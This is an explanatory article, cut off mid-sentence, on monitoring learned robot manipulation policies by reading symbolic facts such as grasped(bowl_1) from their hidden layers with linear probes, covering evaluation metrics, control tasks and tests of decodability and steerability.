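# Monitoring Learned Robot Policies at Runtime with Symbolic States Read from Their Hidden Layers

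## What a learned robot policy computes and what a monitor watches

A learned robot policy is a neural network that turns what a robot's cameras and other sensors register into the robot's next movement. Engineers record demonstrations, usually by having a person steer the arm by remote control, and train the network to output the demonstrated movement in each recorded situation. Many of these policies are now vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes them as replacing an older design in which separate modules handle perception, planning and control.

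In the older design, the perception module typically passed explicit facts to the planner, such as which object stood where, and any other program could check those facts too. A VLA has only hidden states, which are long vectors of numbers, between the image and the movement. Since early 2025, a few research groups have trained small classifiers that turn these vectors into statements such as "the gripper holds the bowl". A second program, called a runtime monitor, can then compare the statements with what should be true at that point in the task.

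### The bowl and the plate

One example is the task "pick up the black bowl and put it on the plate". It comes from *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a simulation benchmark of 130 manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations of each. The task belongs to LIBERO-Spatial, a suite of ten tasks that all involve putting a bowl on a plate. Each scene contains two identical bowls, so the full instruction identifies the right one by its location, for instance between the plate and a ramekin (a small dish).

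The simulator tracks the position of every object, and each task's goal is a logical formula. A rollout is one attempt at a task. It ends in success as soon as the formula becomes true, or otherwise at a time limit.

### One control step

OpenVLA, an open-source policy with seven billion parameters, is the simpler of the two networks that most of the monitoring research uses. At each step it receives the instruction and one camera image of 224 by 224 pixels. Two image encoders split the image into small patches and compute a vector of features for each. SigLIP is better at identifying objects, and DINOv2 is better at capturing fine spatial detail. A small network called the projector then converts the patch vectors into the format that a language model uses for words. The image patches and words then form a single sequence of tokens, each with its own vector.

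The sequence goes into Llama 2, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer computes a correction to the vector at every position, drawing on the other positions as it does so, and adds it to what was there:

*h*ᵢ₊₁ = *h*ᵢ + *f*ᵢ(*h*ᵢ, other positions)

In this way, the vector at the last word of the instruction can carry information about the bowl in the image. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) count 33 hidden states, one before the first layer and one after each of the 32 layers. Each state has 4,096 numbers per token, so a single token has about 135,000 unlabeled numbers at each control step.

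The policy's final output is a movement, given as seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. *OpenVLA* (2024) adapts a language model to produce these numbers. It divides the usual range of each number into 256 bins and replaces the 256 least used entries in Llama's vocabulary with those bins. The network then generates a movement one bin at a time, as it would generate the words of a sentence. It produces about six movements a second on a single high-end graphics card. After each movement, the camera supplies a new image and the computation starts again.

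π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, has two networks where OpenVLA has one. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, started from PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 18 layers and 2,048 numbers per position, and attached a smaller "action expert", also of 18 layers but with 1,024 numbers per position. The action expert begins with random noise in the shape of fifty future movements and corrects the noise in ten passes until a usable sequence remains, a method known as flow matching. The result is an action chunk. At the 50 commands a second that Physical Intelligence's own robots use, a chunk covers one second. Robots often execute only the first part of a chunk before the policy computes a fresh one.

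π0.5's hidden states refresh once per chunk, while OpenVLA's refresh with every movement, so a monitor of π0.5 gets fewer readings. In π0.5, information also flows only from the vision-language backbone to the action expert. A classifier on the backbone therefore has access to the scene, the instruction and the arm's current pose, but not to the movement the expert generated from the noise, at least until the next image shows the result.

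π0.5 does put something into words. In the version that Black and colleagues describe, it first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then computes movements for that subtask. This is a plan for what comes next. Whether the last subtask worked is something a reader can only guess from it.

### Facts about the scene as atoms

A monitor that checks facts needs a fixed notation for them, and researchers borrow one from logic. A predicate is a property or relation with empty places for objects, such as grasped(*x*) or on(*x*, *y*). An atom is a predicate with those places filled, such as on(bowl_1, plate_1), and at any moment it is either true or false. The symbolic state is the list of all tracked atoms with their truth values at one moment. LIBERO's goal formulas use the same notation, and the bowl task is complete when on(bowl_1, plate_1) becomes true.

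Lu and colleagues label four moments at which the symbolic state of this task changes. Three of the atoms run as follows:

| Moment | on-table(bowl_1) | grasped(bowl_1) | on(bowl_1, plate_1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | true | false | false |
| Gripper closes on the bowl | true | true | false |
| Bowl leaves the table | false | true | false |
| Bowl reaches the plate | false | true | true |

In the last row, on(bowl_1, plate_1) and grasped(bowl_1) are both true because the gripper is still holding the bowl when the bowl touches the plate. A monitor with the plausible rule that an object on a plate cannot also be in the gripper would raise an alarm just as the task succeeds.

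The complete list is much longer than three atoms. Lu and colleagues use nine predicates for objects, such as left-of, behind, inside and open, and two for the robot's activity, grasped and should-move-towards. Filling these in with every suitable combination of objects from the LIBERO-Spatial scene gives 224 atoms about objects and 12 about the robot. Most of them stay the same throughout the task, since the robot doesn't move the cabinet or turn on the stove. Unlike the other predicates, should-move-towards describes what the robot ought to do next, so no camera could confirm an atom such as should-move-towards(bowl_1).

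In simulation, the true symbolic state is available because the simulator stores every position, but the policy never receives it. On a real robot the true state is unavailable, so it is useful to estimate it from the policy's hidden states. Simple classifiers called linear probes can do this.

### Failure without an error message

At every step, OpenVLA assigns each of its seven outputs to one of 256 bins. Every bin is a setting for the arm or the gripper, and none reports a problem such as a slipped bowl. π0.5 likewise outputs fifty movements whatever noise it starts from. A failing policy therefore keeps moving the robot. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) documents rollouts in which the gripper closes on empty air, and the arm then moves to the destination and opens the gripper there.

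Learned robot policies fail often enough for monitoring to matter. After training on LIBERO demonstrations, OpenVLA succeeded in 84.7% of LIBERO-Spatial rollouts, which used scenes similar to those in its training data. *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a failure detector for VLAs, reports typical success rates of 80–90% on tasks seen in training and 30–60% on new ones.

A policy can fail at a familiar task when the camera moves. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten policies that do well on LIBERO, changing one thing at a time. OpenVLA fell from 76.5% success to 1.1% under changed camera views, to 4.4% under changed lighting, and to 31.6% when extra objects appeared or the target object was moved. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, fell from 94.2% to 15.8%, 79.6% and 70.4%, respectively, under the same changes. Some of the changes were large, such as moving the camera to twice its original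 distance or far around the scene, so these results don't show that a slight camera shift would cause similar failures.

Newer policies have closed part of the gap, but unevenly. The method in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) has a 98.3% success rate under changed lighting, 82.1% under changed layouts and 69.7% under changed camera views. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) reaches 98.2% on the original tasks, but only 60.9% with the camera moved and 58.4% with the layout changed. The protocol for these tests allows training only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations. Training on more varied data can help considerably, especially with camera changes. When Fei and colleagues trained a variant of OpenVLA on more than 20,000 demonstrations with varied scenes, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes and from 68.7% to 77.6% under layout changes.

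The layout failures arise mainly because the policies reach for the place where an object stood during training. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tested six VLAs on tasks in which the requested object had swapped places with another. In five of them, the gripper first closed almost exclusively at the requested object's training position, on whatever was there now. π0.5 usually did the same, though it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. In the bowl task, the robot would smoothly grasp and deliver the wrong object without visible hesitation. More varied training data will make such cases rarer but is unlikely to cover every kitchen, so the robot needs some signal in the remaining cases that lets it stop, go back a step or call a person.

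### Monitors and their mistakes

A runtime monitor supplies that signal. It is a program that gives the rollout a score while the rollout is still going on, higher when things look worse, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, write the moment of the alarm as

*T* = the first step *t* at which *s*(*t*) > *δ*, or infinity if there is none

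where *s* is the score and *δ* the threshold. The score at step *t* may use everything up to that step and nothing after it. This sounds obvious, but it separates a monitor from a program that judges finished videos, which has a far easier job.

An internal monitor reads the policy's hidden states, while an external monitor uses camera images, other sensors or the movements that the policy outputs. Some external monitors are themselves large models, such as a vision-language model that estimates from the camera images how far the task has come. Internal monitors need little computation, because the policy has already computed the hidden states and the monitor only has to multiply them by some weights. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that theirs ran 5 to 20,000 times as fast as an external monitor built on a large model. But if the hidden states carry the wrong information about the bowl, an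 internal monitor reads that wrong information, while an external monitor with its own view of the table might still detect that the gripper is empty.

Every monitor makes two kinds of mistake, and two rates keep track of them. The false-positive rate is the share of successful rollouts that set off an alarm. The true-positive rate is the share of failed rollouts that do. With *H* for the time limit,

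false-positive rate = P(*T* ≤ *H* | success), true-positive rate = P(*T* ≤ *H* | failure)

The monitor raises an alarm if its score crosses the threshold at any step, so a single crossing in a successful 200-step rollout is a false alarm.

Both rates depend on the threshold, so they are hard to compare between monitors that use different thresholds. Researchers usually compare monitors by AUROC instead, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Suppose a monitor watches four rollouts of the bowl task, and the highest scores are 0.9 and 0.4 for the two failures and 0.5 and 0.1 for the two successes. Of the four possible pairs of a failure and a success, the failure has the higher score in all but one (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1.0.

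The name comes from another way to calculate the same number. At a threshold of 0.6, the monitor catches one of the two failures with no false alarms. At 0.3, it catches both, but the success at 0.5 also triggers it, so the false-positive rate is one half. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, a curve first used in radar, and the area under it is again 0.75.

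The better version of the detector in *SAFE*, an internal monitor, scored about 0.73 on OpenVLA in LIBERO, both on tasks in its training set and on tasks outside it. That is better than guessing but far from reliable enough to use unsupervised.

An AUROC over whole rollouts also doesn't depend on when the alarm is raised. An alarm two seconds after the bowl has hit the floor counts as much as one raised while the gripper is still closing beside it. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore marked by hand the failure onset in each failed rollout, the step at which the mistake occurs, and used it to compute a second AUROC over single steps. They also recorded how much of the rollout had gone by when the alarm came, because a monitor can have a high AUROC over single steps and still raise the alarm too late to save the bowl.

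## Reading predicates from hidden layers with linear probes

A linear probe is about the simplest program that can turn a hidden state into a true-or-false atom. Researchers freeze a trained network's weights, record its hidden states as it runs, and train a separate classifier to predict a known fact from each recorded vector. The classifier computes little more than a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, so good predictions suggest that the fact was already close to explicit there. Researchers had used such probes on language models, for instance to track the properties of objects through a text, before Lu and colleagues tried them on OpenVLA in early 2025.

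The researchers wanted to know how well a probe could predict facts about objects, such as which bowl is on the plate, and facts about the robot's activity, such as whether it has grasped the bowl. They expected facts about objects to appear in OpenVLA's earlier layers, because these seem to be basic visual and spatial information. They expected facts about the activity to appear later, once the network has combined the image with the instruction. The practical aim was to pass the probe's predictions to a symbolic reasoning system that could follow the task while OpenVLA moved the arm.

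### Labels from the simulator

A probe is trained on labeled examples. To produce the labels, Lu and colleagues wrote detector functions that use the LIBERO simulator to determine whether each atom is true at a given step. Each step has 224 labels for object atoms and 12 for the robot's activity. They paired these labels with the 33 hidden states that OpenVLA produced at the same step, which trained the probe to identify the current state rather than predict a later one.

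They ran OpenVLA on each of the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks until it had succeeded five times, which gave 50 rollouts. They excluded failed attempts, so the probes never trained on failures such as a dropped bowl or a gripper that had closed on air.

Lu and colleagues then assigned each rollout as a whole to either the training set or the test set. Neighboring frames of a rollout look almost the same, so a random split of frames would have put near-copies of the test frames into the training set. Even with their split, a test rollout can show the same task and furniture as a training rollout.

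They also dropped every atom that was true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the training frames. With the stove always off, for example, a probe could get turned-on(stove_1) right every time by answering "false". This filter removed the predicates turned-on and on-table entirely. Losing on-table is a little surprising, since on-table(bowl_1) becomes false whenever the robot lifts that bowl, but Lu and colleagues explain that most objects never leave the table. Their results cover the remaining seven object predicates and the two about the robot. They did not rebalance the true and false examples of the remaining atoms or rescale the hidden states.

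### From a vector to grasped(bowl_1)

The probe computes

*ŷ* = *σ*(*Wh* + *b*), where *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here *h* is the vector of 4,096 numbers from one layer. *W* is a table of weights with one row per atom and 4,096 columns, and *b* holds one extra number per atom. The sigmoid function *σ* maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the result *ŷ* has one entry per atom.

The probe computes the value of grasped(bowl_1) using only that atom's row of weights. Suppose the hidden state had three numbers instead of 4,096, and the trained weights were (2, −1, 0.4) with a bias of −0.8. Early in the rollout, with the gripper still above the table, the hidden state might be (−0.6, 0.9, 0.5). The weighted sum is then −1.2 − 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.8 = −2.7, which the sigmoid turns into 0.06. Once the gripper has closed on the bowl, the hidden state might be (0.8, −1.2, 0.5), which gives 1.6 + 1.2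 + 0.2 − 0.8 = 2.2 and a sigmoid of 0.90. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the atom changes from 0 to 1.

Training finds the weights. For each atom and each frame, the loss is

−[*y* log *ŷ* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *ŷ*)]

where *y* is the simulator's label, 0 or 1. If the bowl really is in the gripper, an output of 0.90 costs 0.11. If it isn't, the same output costs 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive. A standard optimizer called Adam adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average loss.

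Giving each atom its own row keeps the problem manageable. A classifier that chose among complete symbolic states would have to distinguish 2¹² = 4,096 combinations for the 12 robot atoms alone, and 2²²⁴ for the object atoms. However, because no constraint links the rows, the probe can output that bowl_1 is both on the plate and inside the drawer, and a program that uses the atoms has to detect such contradictions.

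Lu and colleagues trained one probe for object atoms and one for robot atoms on each of the 33 hidden states, 66 in all. They scored each predicate by averaging over its atoms:

acc(predicate) = (1/*N*) · Σ acc(atom *i*)

where *N* is the number of atoms the predicate still has after filtering. If grasped had four atoms, three of them always right and grasped(bowl_1) right 70% of the time, its score would still be 0.925. A monitor that cares about the bowl would need the score for that one atom.

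### High accuracy in almost every layer

Probe accuracy was above 0.90 for all nine predicates in most layers, but much lower in layer 0, the state before Llama's first layer. Lu and colleagues suggest that layer 0 holds only low-level features. Another possible reason is that the probe used the vector of a word in the instruction, though they do not specify which token's vector it used. No information moves between positions before the first layer, so that vector would be the same in every frame, and the probe would give the same answer whatever the camera showed.

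From layer 1 on, the probes predicted object atoms no better in early layers than in late ones, and their predictions of robot atoms did not improve with depth as hypothesized.

Lu and colleagues suggest that their data may have hidden a real difference between layers. Apart from the two bowls, every object is in the same place in all ten tasks, and the goal never varies. A probe could therefore predict most relations between objects from a vector that encodes only which task is running, and the instruction names the task. The predictions may have been so easy that any layer contained enough information to make them. Lu and colleagues conclude that testing their hypotheses requires tasks with different objects, layouts and goals.

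### Contact in unfamiliar houses

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) comes closest so far to that test, for a fact similar to grasped(bowl_1). It examines MolmoBot, a policy trained on large amounts of simulated data. Like π0.5, MolmoBot consists of a vision-language model and an action expert. In MolmoBot, each has 36 layers. The scenes are computer-generated houses with many different objects to pick up, and all results come from houses not used to train the probe.

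The probe predicts contact, meaning that some part of the gripper touches the target object with a force above zero. It is a linear discriminant, which finds the direction in the hidden state that best separates training examples with contact from those without. Its input is the average of the prompt's text-token vectors at layer 24 of the vision-language model. On 299 rollouts, its accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 65% for always giving the more common answer, and its AUROC was 0.954. The vision-language model receives only two camera views and the instruction, with no readings from the arm's joints, so the information about contact must come from the pixels.

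In an ordinary rollout, the gripper touches the object at a predictable stage, so a probe could score well by tracking the stage and ignoring the touch. To test this, the researchers stopped 123 rollouts, held the arm still and teleported the object in one-centimeter steps, either into the open gripper before the robot had reached for it or out of a closed grip. The probe had trained only on undisturbed rollouts, but it still told contact from no contact well above chance. Artificially closing the gripper during the early touches did not lower detection, which suggests that the probe does not simply detect whether the gripper is open or closed. The opposite test, forcing the gripper open during a slip, left only 24 usable arm positions, and the probe gave contact the higher score in 75% of them. Performing well above chance does not show that the probe is reliable enough for a monitor that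 has to notice a slipping bowl.

The same work also includes a probe that predicts whether a pick-and-place rollout is in the reach, grasp, transport or place stage. Failed grasps and their retries count as part of the grasp stage. The probe, a linear discriminant on the action expert, was 92% accurate averaged over the four stages, compared with 25% for guessing.

This reading can be wrong when the scene appears still. MolmoBot receives two frames per camera, taken eight steps apart, and the researchers simulated stillness by giving it the current frame twice. During reach, the decoded stage shifted toward grasp. MolmoBot's actions changed too, with the share of steps that commanded a closed gripper rising by 43 percentage points during reach and falling by 68 points during place. The proposed explanation is that the arm stands still in demonstrations when the gripper opens or closes, so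 the network learned to treat stillness as a sign that the next stage has begun. The probe then correctly reads what the policy is about to do but misidentifies the current stage of the task. The same error could occur when a robot pauses to let a person pass.

### Which layer to read

Lu and colleagues' flat result gives no guidance on the choice of layer, but two other studies do. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, trained probes to predict how the scene would change. They took the embedding of the scene, the averaged vector that represents it at the input to the language model, and subtracted its value now from its value *K* steps later:

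Δ*e* = *e*ₜ₊ₖ − *e*ₜ

The probe had to predict this difference from a hidden state at step *t*. Predicting the later embedding would have been too easy, because the scene hardly changes from one step to the next. The data were 400 rollouts (66,931 steps) from four LIBERO suites, and the hidden states came from layers 7, 15, 22 and 30.

Molinari and colleagues scored the probes with *R*², the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average. On LIBERO-Spatial, the best probe reached 0.14 for one step ahead, 0.25 for three, 0.47 for ten and 0.62 for thirty. Single steps are hard to predict because the change is small compared with the noise. Probes with access to the hidden states beat probes that had only the embedding, in every suite and at every distance. Layer 7 was best for one step ahead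 in all four suites, and layer 15 or 22 was best for thirty steps ahead. Layer 30 was never best.

They interpret this as an internal model of the world. But the policy may simply be repeating practiced motions, which would make its next few seconds predictable. Under either interpretation, a monitor could compare the forecast with what then happens. However, the signal was weaker in versions of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO, and Lu and colleagues probed such a version.

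In MolmoBot, the layer at which a probe can read a fact depends on the fact and on the token. The gripper's position is readable from the first layer on. The target object's position is unreadable from the instruction's tokens until layer 12 and clearest at layers 18 to 21, presumably because the network first has to match the words to something in the image. Contact is readable from the start in the wrist camera's image patches, but only from the middle layers in the outside camera's patches and the text tokens. Lu and colleagues had expected objects to be readable in early layers and actions in late ones. These results suggest instead that facts a single image patch shows are readable early, while facts the network has to assemble from several places become readable later.

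If a policy has two networks, one must also choose which to probe. MolmoBot's action expert receives the joint readings directly, and a probe on it locates the gripper with an average error of 1.1 centimeters. Information about the target object reaches the action expert only through the vision-language model, and probes recover the object's position less accurately there than from the vision-language model. Probes for the arm should therefore read the action expert, and probes for objects should read the vision-language model. Yang and Mokalla's *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models* likewise probes π0.5's action expert for the direction of movement and the state of the gripper.

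### One vector per step or one per token

A layer holds hundreds of token vectors per step, and a probe's designer must choose which to use. The simplest option is to average them. Molinari and colleagues averaged the vectors of all image patches and list this as a limitation, because the average loses the location of a change. If a bowl moves from the table to the gripper, large changes in a few patches shift the average only slightly.

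For contact in MolmoBot, averaging over the text tokens and using only the last token's vector both gave 91.3%. The evidence for contact was spread over the whole image rather than confined to the patches that show the fingers.

Relations between objects are harder to read. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* looked for a map of everything on the table in MolmoBot and found none. MolmoBot's text tokens carry the position of the object named in the instruction, while other objects show up only in the image patches where they are visible. Most of Lu and colleagues' 224 atoms concern pairs such as the ramekin and the cabinet, which matter little to the task. If OpenVLA works like MolmoBot, a probe on a text token would find little about such pairs in truly varied scenes, and the high accuracy on LIBERO-Spatial would not carry over. That could be acceptable for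 a monitor, since the instruction names both objects in on(bowl_1, plate_1). However, nobody has tested whether a probe could detect an extra object that blocks the way.

The probes locate even the named object less precisely than the *R*² of 0.75 for its position suggests. Part of that score came from the height of the table, which differs from house to house. Removing each house's average lowered the *R*² to 0.57.

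Whether averaged or separate tokens work better also depends on the network. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) studied six policies and compared the two options for sparse autoencoders, a related method that finds features without labels. π0.5 did better with separate tokens, X-VLA did better with an average, and SmolVLA did about equally well with either.

### Linear or non-linear

A more flexible probe might find facts that a weighted sum misses, but it might also compute them itself, and then its accuracy would reflect the probe more than the policy. Molinari and colleagues trained both a linear probe and a small two-layer network. The linear probe had the higher *R*² in 42 of 48 comparisons. At a 95% confidence level, it was significantly better in 13, and the other 35 showed no significant difference. The two-layer network has many more weights to fit, and Molinari and colleagues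 concede that 400 rollouts may have been too few for it.

In MolmoBot, a single linear probe read the distance between gripper and target less accurately than two probes, one for each part of the range. The hidden state encodes this distance along two nearly unrelated directions, one for the approach and one for the last 15 centimeters. Erasing the far-range directions ruined the far-range reading but not the near-range one, and erasing the near-range directions did the opposite. The two probes had average errors of about 1.3 centimeters up close and 3.6 centimeters farther out. The same two scales appeared in π0.5 and in a third policy, MolmoAct2, on recordings from real robots. An atom such as "the gripper is within two centimeters of the bowl" would need a probe trained on close distances, but that probe can still be linear.

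### Why OpenVLA can look readable and unreadable

In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer to read the position and orientation of the robot's hand, the state of its gripper, and the changes the policy was about to make to each. For continuous quantities, they compared the probe's average error with the error from always predicting the average value. For the gripper, which is open or closed, they compared the probe's accuracy with the accuracy of always predicting the more common state.

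Their 2026 abstract at the machine-learning conference ICML reports that features related to action could be read accurately from π0.5 but were "poorly linearly separable" in OpenVLA, meaning that no weighted sum of the hidden activations separated their values well. This seems to conflict with the accuracy above 0.90 for grasped and should-move-towards in OpenVLA.

Both results can be true because the targets differ a lot. The atom should-move-towards(bowl_1) stays true for the whole approach, which lasts dozens of steps, so a probe can predict it from rough information about the stage of the task. The next change in the hand's rotation is a small number that differs at every step, about every sixth of a second, so predicting it takes more precise information. OpenVLA also generates its seven output numbers one after another, so the vector at the end of the instruction may not yet contain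 the later ones.

Lu and colleagues also used a different measure, the share of correct yes-or-no answers averaged over many atoms. Most of these atoms rarely change, so a probe can score well by always guessing their usual values. A probe can't score well this way when error is measured relative to the average value.

OpenVLA's poor results were probably due at least partly to the data or the setup. Lu and colleagues took a version of OpenVLA trained on LIBERO-Spatial and tested it on the same benchmark. Buurmeijer and colleagues tested OpenVLA on BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings from real robots, but tested π0.5 on simulated LIBERO scenes. Their comparison therefore changes both the network and the data, and real recordings are messier. A revised version of *Observing and Controlling Features* covers four policies and drops the contrast, reporting that linear probes recovered information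 about state and action in both kinds of architecture.

These results don't show whether linear probes can read atoms like on(bowl_1, plate_1), because Buurmeijer and colleagues probed only the robot's own state and movements, and they list spatial relationships as an open problem.

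## What a probe's accuracy does and does not show

A probe can score above 0.90 by always outputting an atom's usual value, or by detecting some other fact that happens to change at the same moment. An accuracy that high therefore doesn't by itself show that OpenVLA represents whether the bowl is in the gripper, or that a monitor could rely on the reading.

### Atoms that are rarely true

The goal atom on(bowl_1, plate_1) becomes true only at the end of a successful rollout. Suppose it is true in 50 of 1,000 frames, or 5%. A program that always outputs "false" is right in the other 950 frames. Its accuracy is 95%, although it never detects the bowl on the plate. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by scoring the two kinds of frame separately:

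balanced accuracy = ½ × (accuracy on frames where the atom is true + accuracy on frames where it is false)

The constant program's balanced accuracy is ½ × (0 + 1) = 50%, the same as a coin flip's. Suppose a probe detects the bowl in 30 of the 50 true frames and wrongly outputs "true" in 20 of the 950 others. It is right in 960 frames, so its accuracy is 96%, only one point above the constant program's, but its balanced accuracy is 79%.

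A probe that always outputs "false" scores 98% on an atom that is true in 2% of frames, and such an atom passes the 1% filter that Lu and colleagues applied. Their plain accuracies therefore don't show how far the probes beat constant guessing. The goal atom may be among the worst cases. The rollout ends when it becomes true, so it could be true in just one frame of 100, right at the filter's limit.

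A probe can't get a high AUROC by always giving the same answer, but AUROC can still make a probe for rare events look better than it is. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a linear probe to pick out the last steps before a failure, in rollouts where a black rectangle hid part of the camera image. Its AUROC over single steps was 0.972, but the area under its precision-recall curve was only 0.352. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the true-positive rate.

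A probe can have a high true-positive rate and a low false-positive rate even when most of its alarms are false, because ordinary steps far outnumber the steps before a failure. If 10 steps in 1,000 come just before a failure, a probe might flag 9 of them and also 50 of the other 990. Its true-positive rate would be 90% and its false-positive rate about 5%, but only 9 of its 59 alarms would be correct.

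### Only successful rollouts

Because Lu and colleagues used only successful rollouts, their accuracy describes the cases in which nobody needs a monitor.

In a successful rollout, the gripper closes, the bowl sits between its fingers, the arm starts to rise, and should-move-towards switches from the bowl to the plate, all at almost the same moment. A probe for grasped(bowl_1) could rely on any of these and score about the same. But if the gripper closed beside the bowl and the arm rose anyway, a probe that had learned to detect a closed gripper would output that the robot holds the bowl, and the monitor would raise no alarm. The test set had no such frames, so the accuracy doesn't show which fact the probe had learned.

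Training on successes alone is easier to defend, because failures come in many forms and someone has to mark where each one begins. Bhardwaj and colleagues also trained their progress monitor's probe only on successes, but half of the 600 simulated rollouts they tested it on were failures.

### Control tasks

A probe with thousands of weights can also memorize a lot. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much. Their probes used the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. They then created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and keeping that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe has to memorize which word has which one. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its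 accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes do equally well on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer could learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. This supports the choice of linear probes for OpenVLA, though even the linear probe got most of the random tags right.

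Choosing a layer by probe accuracy can also mislead. Hewitt and Liang got 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second, but selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. The first layer may have scored higher only because word identity is easier to read from it. Lu and colleagues connected their monitoring system to the layers where the probes had been most accurate and ran no control task.

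*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too different from the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best possible solution to the control task is therefore a lookup table, which has little to do with grammar.

The LIBERO-Spatial probes, though, may only be acting as lookup tables from tasks to truth values, since knowing the task is enough to predict most relations between objects. A suitable control would assign every atom a random truth value for each of the ten tasks, fixed throughout the task. A linear probe could probably fit these values almost perfectly. The control would be less informative for grasped(bowl_1), which changes partway through every rollout.

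### Weak decodability, strong decodability and steerability

Control tasks test the probe. They don't show whether its reading depends on the right parts of the input, or whether the policy uses the fact at all. Two months before their paper on progress monitors, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, gave these questions separate definitions. Let *x* be the policy's input, *z* the hidden state it produces at some layer and *ζ* the true value of the quantity of interest. With *φ*(*z*) = *w* · *z* + *b* as the probe's output, the average error over *K* examples is

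*R* = (1/*K*) · Σ ℓ(*φ*(*z*ₖ), *ζ*ₖ)

where ℓ is a loss such as the squared difference. A quantity is *weakly decodable* if this error is low on new examples of the same kind as the training examples. Every accuracy that Lu and colleagues report is a measurement of weak decodability.

*Strong decodability* requires the reading to change correctly when the input changes. Let *𝒯* be a change to the input that alters the true value, such as taking the bowl out of the closed gripper. The same probe, without retraining, must have a low error on the changed inputs:

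*R*(*𝒯*) = (1/*K*) · Σ ℓ(*φ*(*z*(*𝒯*(*x*ₖ))), *ζ*(*𝒯*(*x*ₖ)))

A probe that had learned to detect a closed gripper would fail here, since it would still output "grasped" after the bowl had gone.

*Steerability* concerns the policy's actions. Here the input stays as it is, and the experimenter edits the hidden state so that the probe's reading takes the value it should have after the change:

*z̃* = *z* + [(*ζ*(*𝒯*(*x*)) − *ζ*(*x*)) / ‖*w*‖²] · *w*

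Dividing by ‖*w*‖², the sum of the squared weights, makes the reading move by exactly the intended amount. Suppose the reading should fall by 0.2 and *w* = (0.3, 0.4). Then ‖*w*‖² = 0.25, and the formula adds (−0.2 / 0.25) · *w* = −0.8 · *w* = (−0.24, −0.32) to the hidden state. The reading changes by 0.3 × (−0.24) + 0.4 × (−0.32) = −0.2.

The last step compares what the policy does with the edited hidden state and what it does when the input really changes:

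*R*_S = (1/*K*) · Σ *d*(*π*(*z̃*ₖ), *π*(*z*(*𝒯*(*x*ₖ))))

where *π* gives the policy's distribution over actions and *d* measures the distance between two distributions. If grasped(bowl_1) were steerable, an edit that turned it to "false" would send the arm back for a bowl that it was already holding.

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* calls a feature controllable if an edit brings the robot's behavior into a chosen range. Steerability is a stricter standard because it also requires the robot to act as it would have if the world had really been different.

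### Swapping the noun

Bhardwaj and colleagues applied all three tests to task progress in π0.5. They define progress as the share of the demonstration that remains, *τ* = 1 − *t*/*T*, so it starts at 1 and falls to 0. The policy had trained on 500 demonstrations for each of ten tasks in VLABench, a simulation benchmark.

A weak probe was enough to decode progress, with a linear probe at layer 0 of the language model reaching an *R*² of 0.95. When probes of increasing size were trained on progress labels shuffled across all frames, even the large ones did much worse than on the true labels. This control is easier to pass than Hewitt and Liang's, in which a probe can memorize each word's tag and reuse it when the word recurs in a new sentence. Fully shuffled labels have no pattern that could carry over to a new rollout.

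A probe could also read progress, though less accurately, from PaliGemma, the model that π0.5 was built from, which had not been trained on any robot data. PaliGemma does not output movements, so a probe's success in reading progress from a network is no evidence that the network uses progress to control anything.

To test strong decodability, the researchers took recorded demonstrations of tasks such as "put the pear onto the plate" and reran π0.5 on the same images and joint readings, with "apple" in place of "pear" in the instruction. A robot carrying a pear has made no progress with an apple, so the probe's reading should have stayed near 1. Instead, the layer-0 probe gave almost the same falling curve as before, apparently because it relied on the images alone. Its training data did not discourage this, because the arm in every demonstration was carrying out the instruction.

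A new probe did better. The researchers added hidden states from the swapped prompts to the training data, with *τ* = 1 as the label, and moved to layer 10. Adding the examples was not enough, because the probe could raise its output on all inputs without learning to distinguish the two prompts. They therefore added a penalty for each pair of hidden states from the same frame:

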